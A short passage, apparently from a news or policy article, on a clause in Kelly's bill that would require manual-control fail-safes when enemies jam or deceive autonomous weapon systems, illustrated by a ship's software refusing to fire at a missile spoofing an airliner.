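A clause in Kelly's bill could limit hard blocks more directly. It would require fail-safes that give people manual control when an enemy jams, deceives or attacks an autonomous system, again where appropriate to the design. If an enemy missile imitated an airliner's signal and the ship's software refused to fire, the captain would have a strong case for being able to fire manually. But the crew would first have to recognise the deception as the missile approached.
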